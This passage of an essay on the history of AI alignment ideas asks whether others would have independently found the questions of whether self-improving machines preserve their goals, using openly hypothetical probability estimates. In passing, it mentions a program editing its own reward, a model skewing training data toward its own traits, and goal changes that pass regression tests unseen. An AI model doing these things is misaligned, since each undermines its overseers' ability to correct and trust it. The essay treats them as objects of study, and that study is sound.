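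The argument from silence does not show that the yearly chance of somebody outside the institute's circle starting the research would have stayed low. Suppose, with invented figures, that this chance was 1% in 2001 and then grew by 20% a year as more people worked on AI. The probability that somebody would have started by the end of 2015 would be about 53%, and by the end of 2020 about 87%. If the yearly chance had stayed at 1%, the 2020 figure would be only 18%. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether interest in the question would have grown along with the field.

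Events after 2001 can't show whether others would have found the question independently, because the institute's answers were in print by then. As Clancy notes, people who could make a discovery themselves are likely to hear of it first and stop looking. The best comparison would be a group of researchers who had little contact with the others. Clancy describes American mathematicians who learned after the Cold War that Soviet colleagues had long since worked on problems that had stumped the Americans for decades. Soviet writers on cybernetics offer a rough comparison. Kolmogorov and Berg did not ask whether a machine's purpose would survive either, but they knew Wiener's work, so they were not entirely independent.

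### Copying, choosing and checking

So far, "the question" has meant goal preservation as a whole, but its parts have very different histories. There is no need to estimate whether others would have found the copying question independently, because Moore had raised it by 1956. NASA's study and the later rules against machines that can evolve show that engineers could also act on it.

The choosing question took longer. Good touched on it in 1965, and Minsky's robot raised it clearly in 1992, so it had occurred to at least one person without the institute's help. It is less certain that anyone would have turned it into a research problem. Omohundro and Chalmers might have, but both took it up in work connected with the institute's conferences.

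Research on programs that learn from rewards was another route to the choosing question. Once such a program can edit its own code, its designer has to know whether it will edit the reward. Researchers would probably have reached this problem even if they had no interest in an intelligence explosion. Given all this, the chance that someone outside the circle would have published a clear analysis of the choosing question by 2026 is perhaps 85–90%.

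The checking question has a general form, which also arises with Minsky's robot, and a logical form, the Löbian obstacle. Standard computer science leads to the general form. When Yudkowsky invited people to add to his list, one commenter on GreaterWrong offered a consequence of Rice's theorem, a 1950s generalisation of Turing's result. No method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a particular way, although it may still be possible to check a program for a design feature that guarantees the behaviour. The commenter was thinking of people inspecting trained models, but the theorem applies equally to a machine inspecting its successor. Someone would very probably (perhaps 95%) have raised the general question by now.

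By contrast, researchers outside the institute would have had perhaps a one in three chance of finding the Löbian obstacle by 2026. It was identified decades after Löb's theorem, and most of the work on it came from the institute. Anyone who tried to build Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have had a good chance of running into it, and a logician would have recognised it quickly, but hardly anyone was trying to build one. Christiano expects AI systems to judge one another's code much as people do, by looking at behaviour and using ordinary tools. If he is right, few researchers outside the institute would have needed the logical version of the question.

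These percentages are judgments, and another reader could reasonably move any of them by 10 or 20 points, but their order would be harder to change. The copying question came first, from outsiders, and the logical form of the checking question came last, from insiders. The argument from silence is therefore wrong about copying, doubtful about choosing, and fairly strong about the Löbian obstacle.

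### A field led by engineers

Without the institute, engineers would probably have approached the question through faults they could measure, as Lenat did with Eurisko. When an update breaks something that used to work, engineers call it a regression, and they routinely test new versions for it. If a coding agent improves itself and stops refusing harmful requests, that is a regression too. So engineers would probably have begun with copying and the part of checking that tests can do.

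Engineers would have had less reason to ask what kind of successor the old version would choose. A regression test compares what two versions do, and a program's preference about its successor doesn't affect the result until the program has a chance to act on it. The question becomes practical when a model prepares training data for the next one and someone notices that the data favour the model's own traits. Language models have done much of that work only in the last few years. A field led by engineers might therefore have reached the question in the early or middle 2020s, about 20 years after Yudkowsky wrote about it.

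Such a field would probably also have studied behaviour more than goals, because behaviour is easier to measure. If two versions with different goals passed the same tests, an engineer unfamiliar with the theory might see no reason to investigate further.

Commercial pressure might not have led others to the question. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving the problem of AI goals, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. But he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then. If so, engineers would have found the problems that show up in small systems, but might have missed a change of goal that does no visible harm until a system becomes very capable.

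The AI industry would probably also have been different without the institute. Yudkowsky and Soares write that, before founding DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met their first major funder at a conference the institute organised. They also quote Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". If those companies had started later or not at all, capable self-improving systems might have arrived later too. Engineers would then have met the problem later, and the question might have come up at much the same stage of the technology.

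### What would change the estimate

Minsky's chapters reached the public only because he put them on a server, so other early discussions may survive in letters, lecture notes and rejected drafts. Any discussion from before 2001 would suggest that the question was easier to find than it now looks, particularly if it came from someone who had not read the writers discussed here. A search in Russian, Japanese or German would be more informative than another search in English, because people writing in those languages were more likely to have worked independently. If a thorough search found nothing, the argument from silence would be stronger than it is now.

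Scientists in the 1966 survey were asked whether anyone had anticipated their current work. In a similar survey, AI researchers could be asked when they first wondered whether a self-improving machine would keep its goal, and what they had been reading. If nearly all of them named the same few texts, the question would seem to have depended heavily on those texts. But people forget where their ideas came from, so an experiment might be more reliable. Experimenters could give the last page of Good's 1959 lecture to engineering students who know nothing of the later debate, ask them what could go wrong, and count how many mention the later machines' goals.

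A single document could change the estimate for choosing. If Omohundro's notes showed that he had worked out, before meeting anyone from the institute, why a machine would protect its goal, then at least two people would have found the argument without the institute's help, and one of them would have been a researcher ready to publish it.
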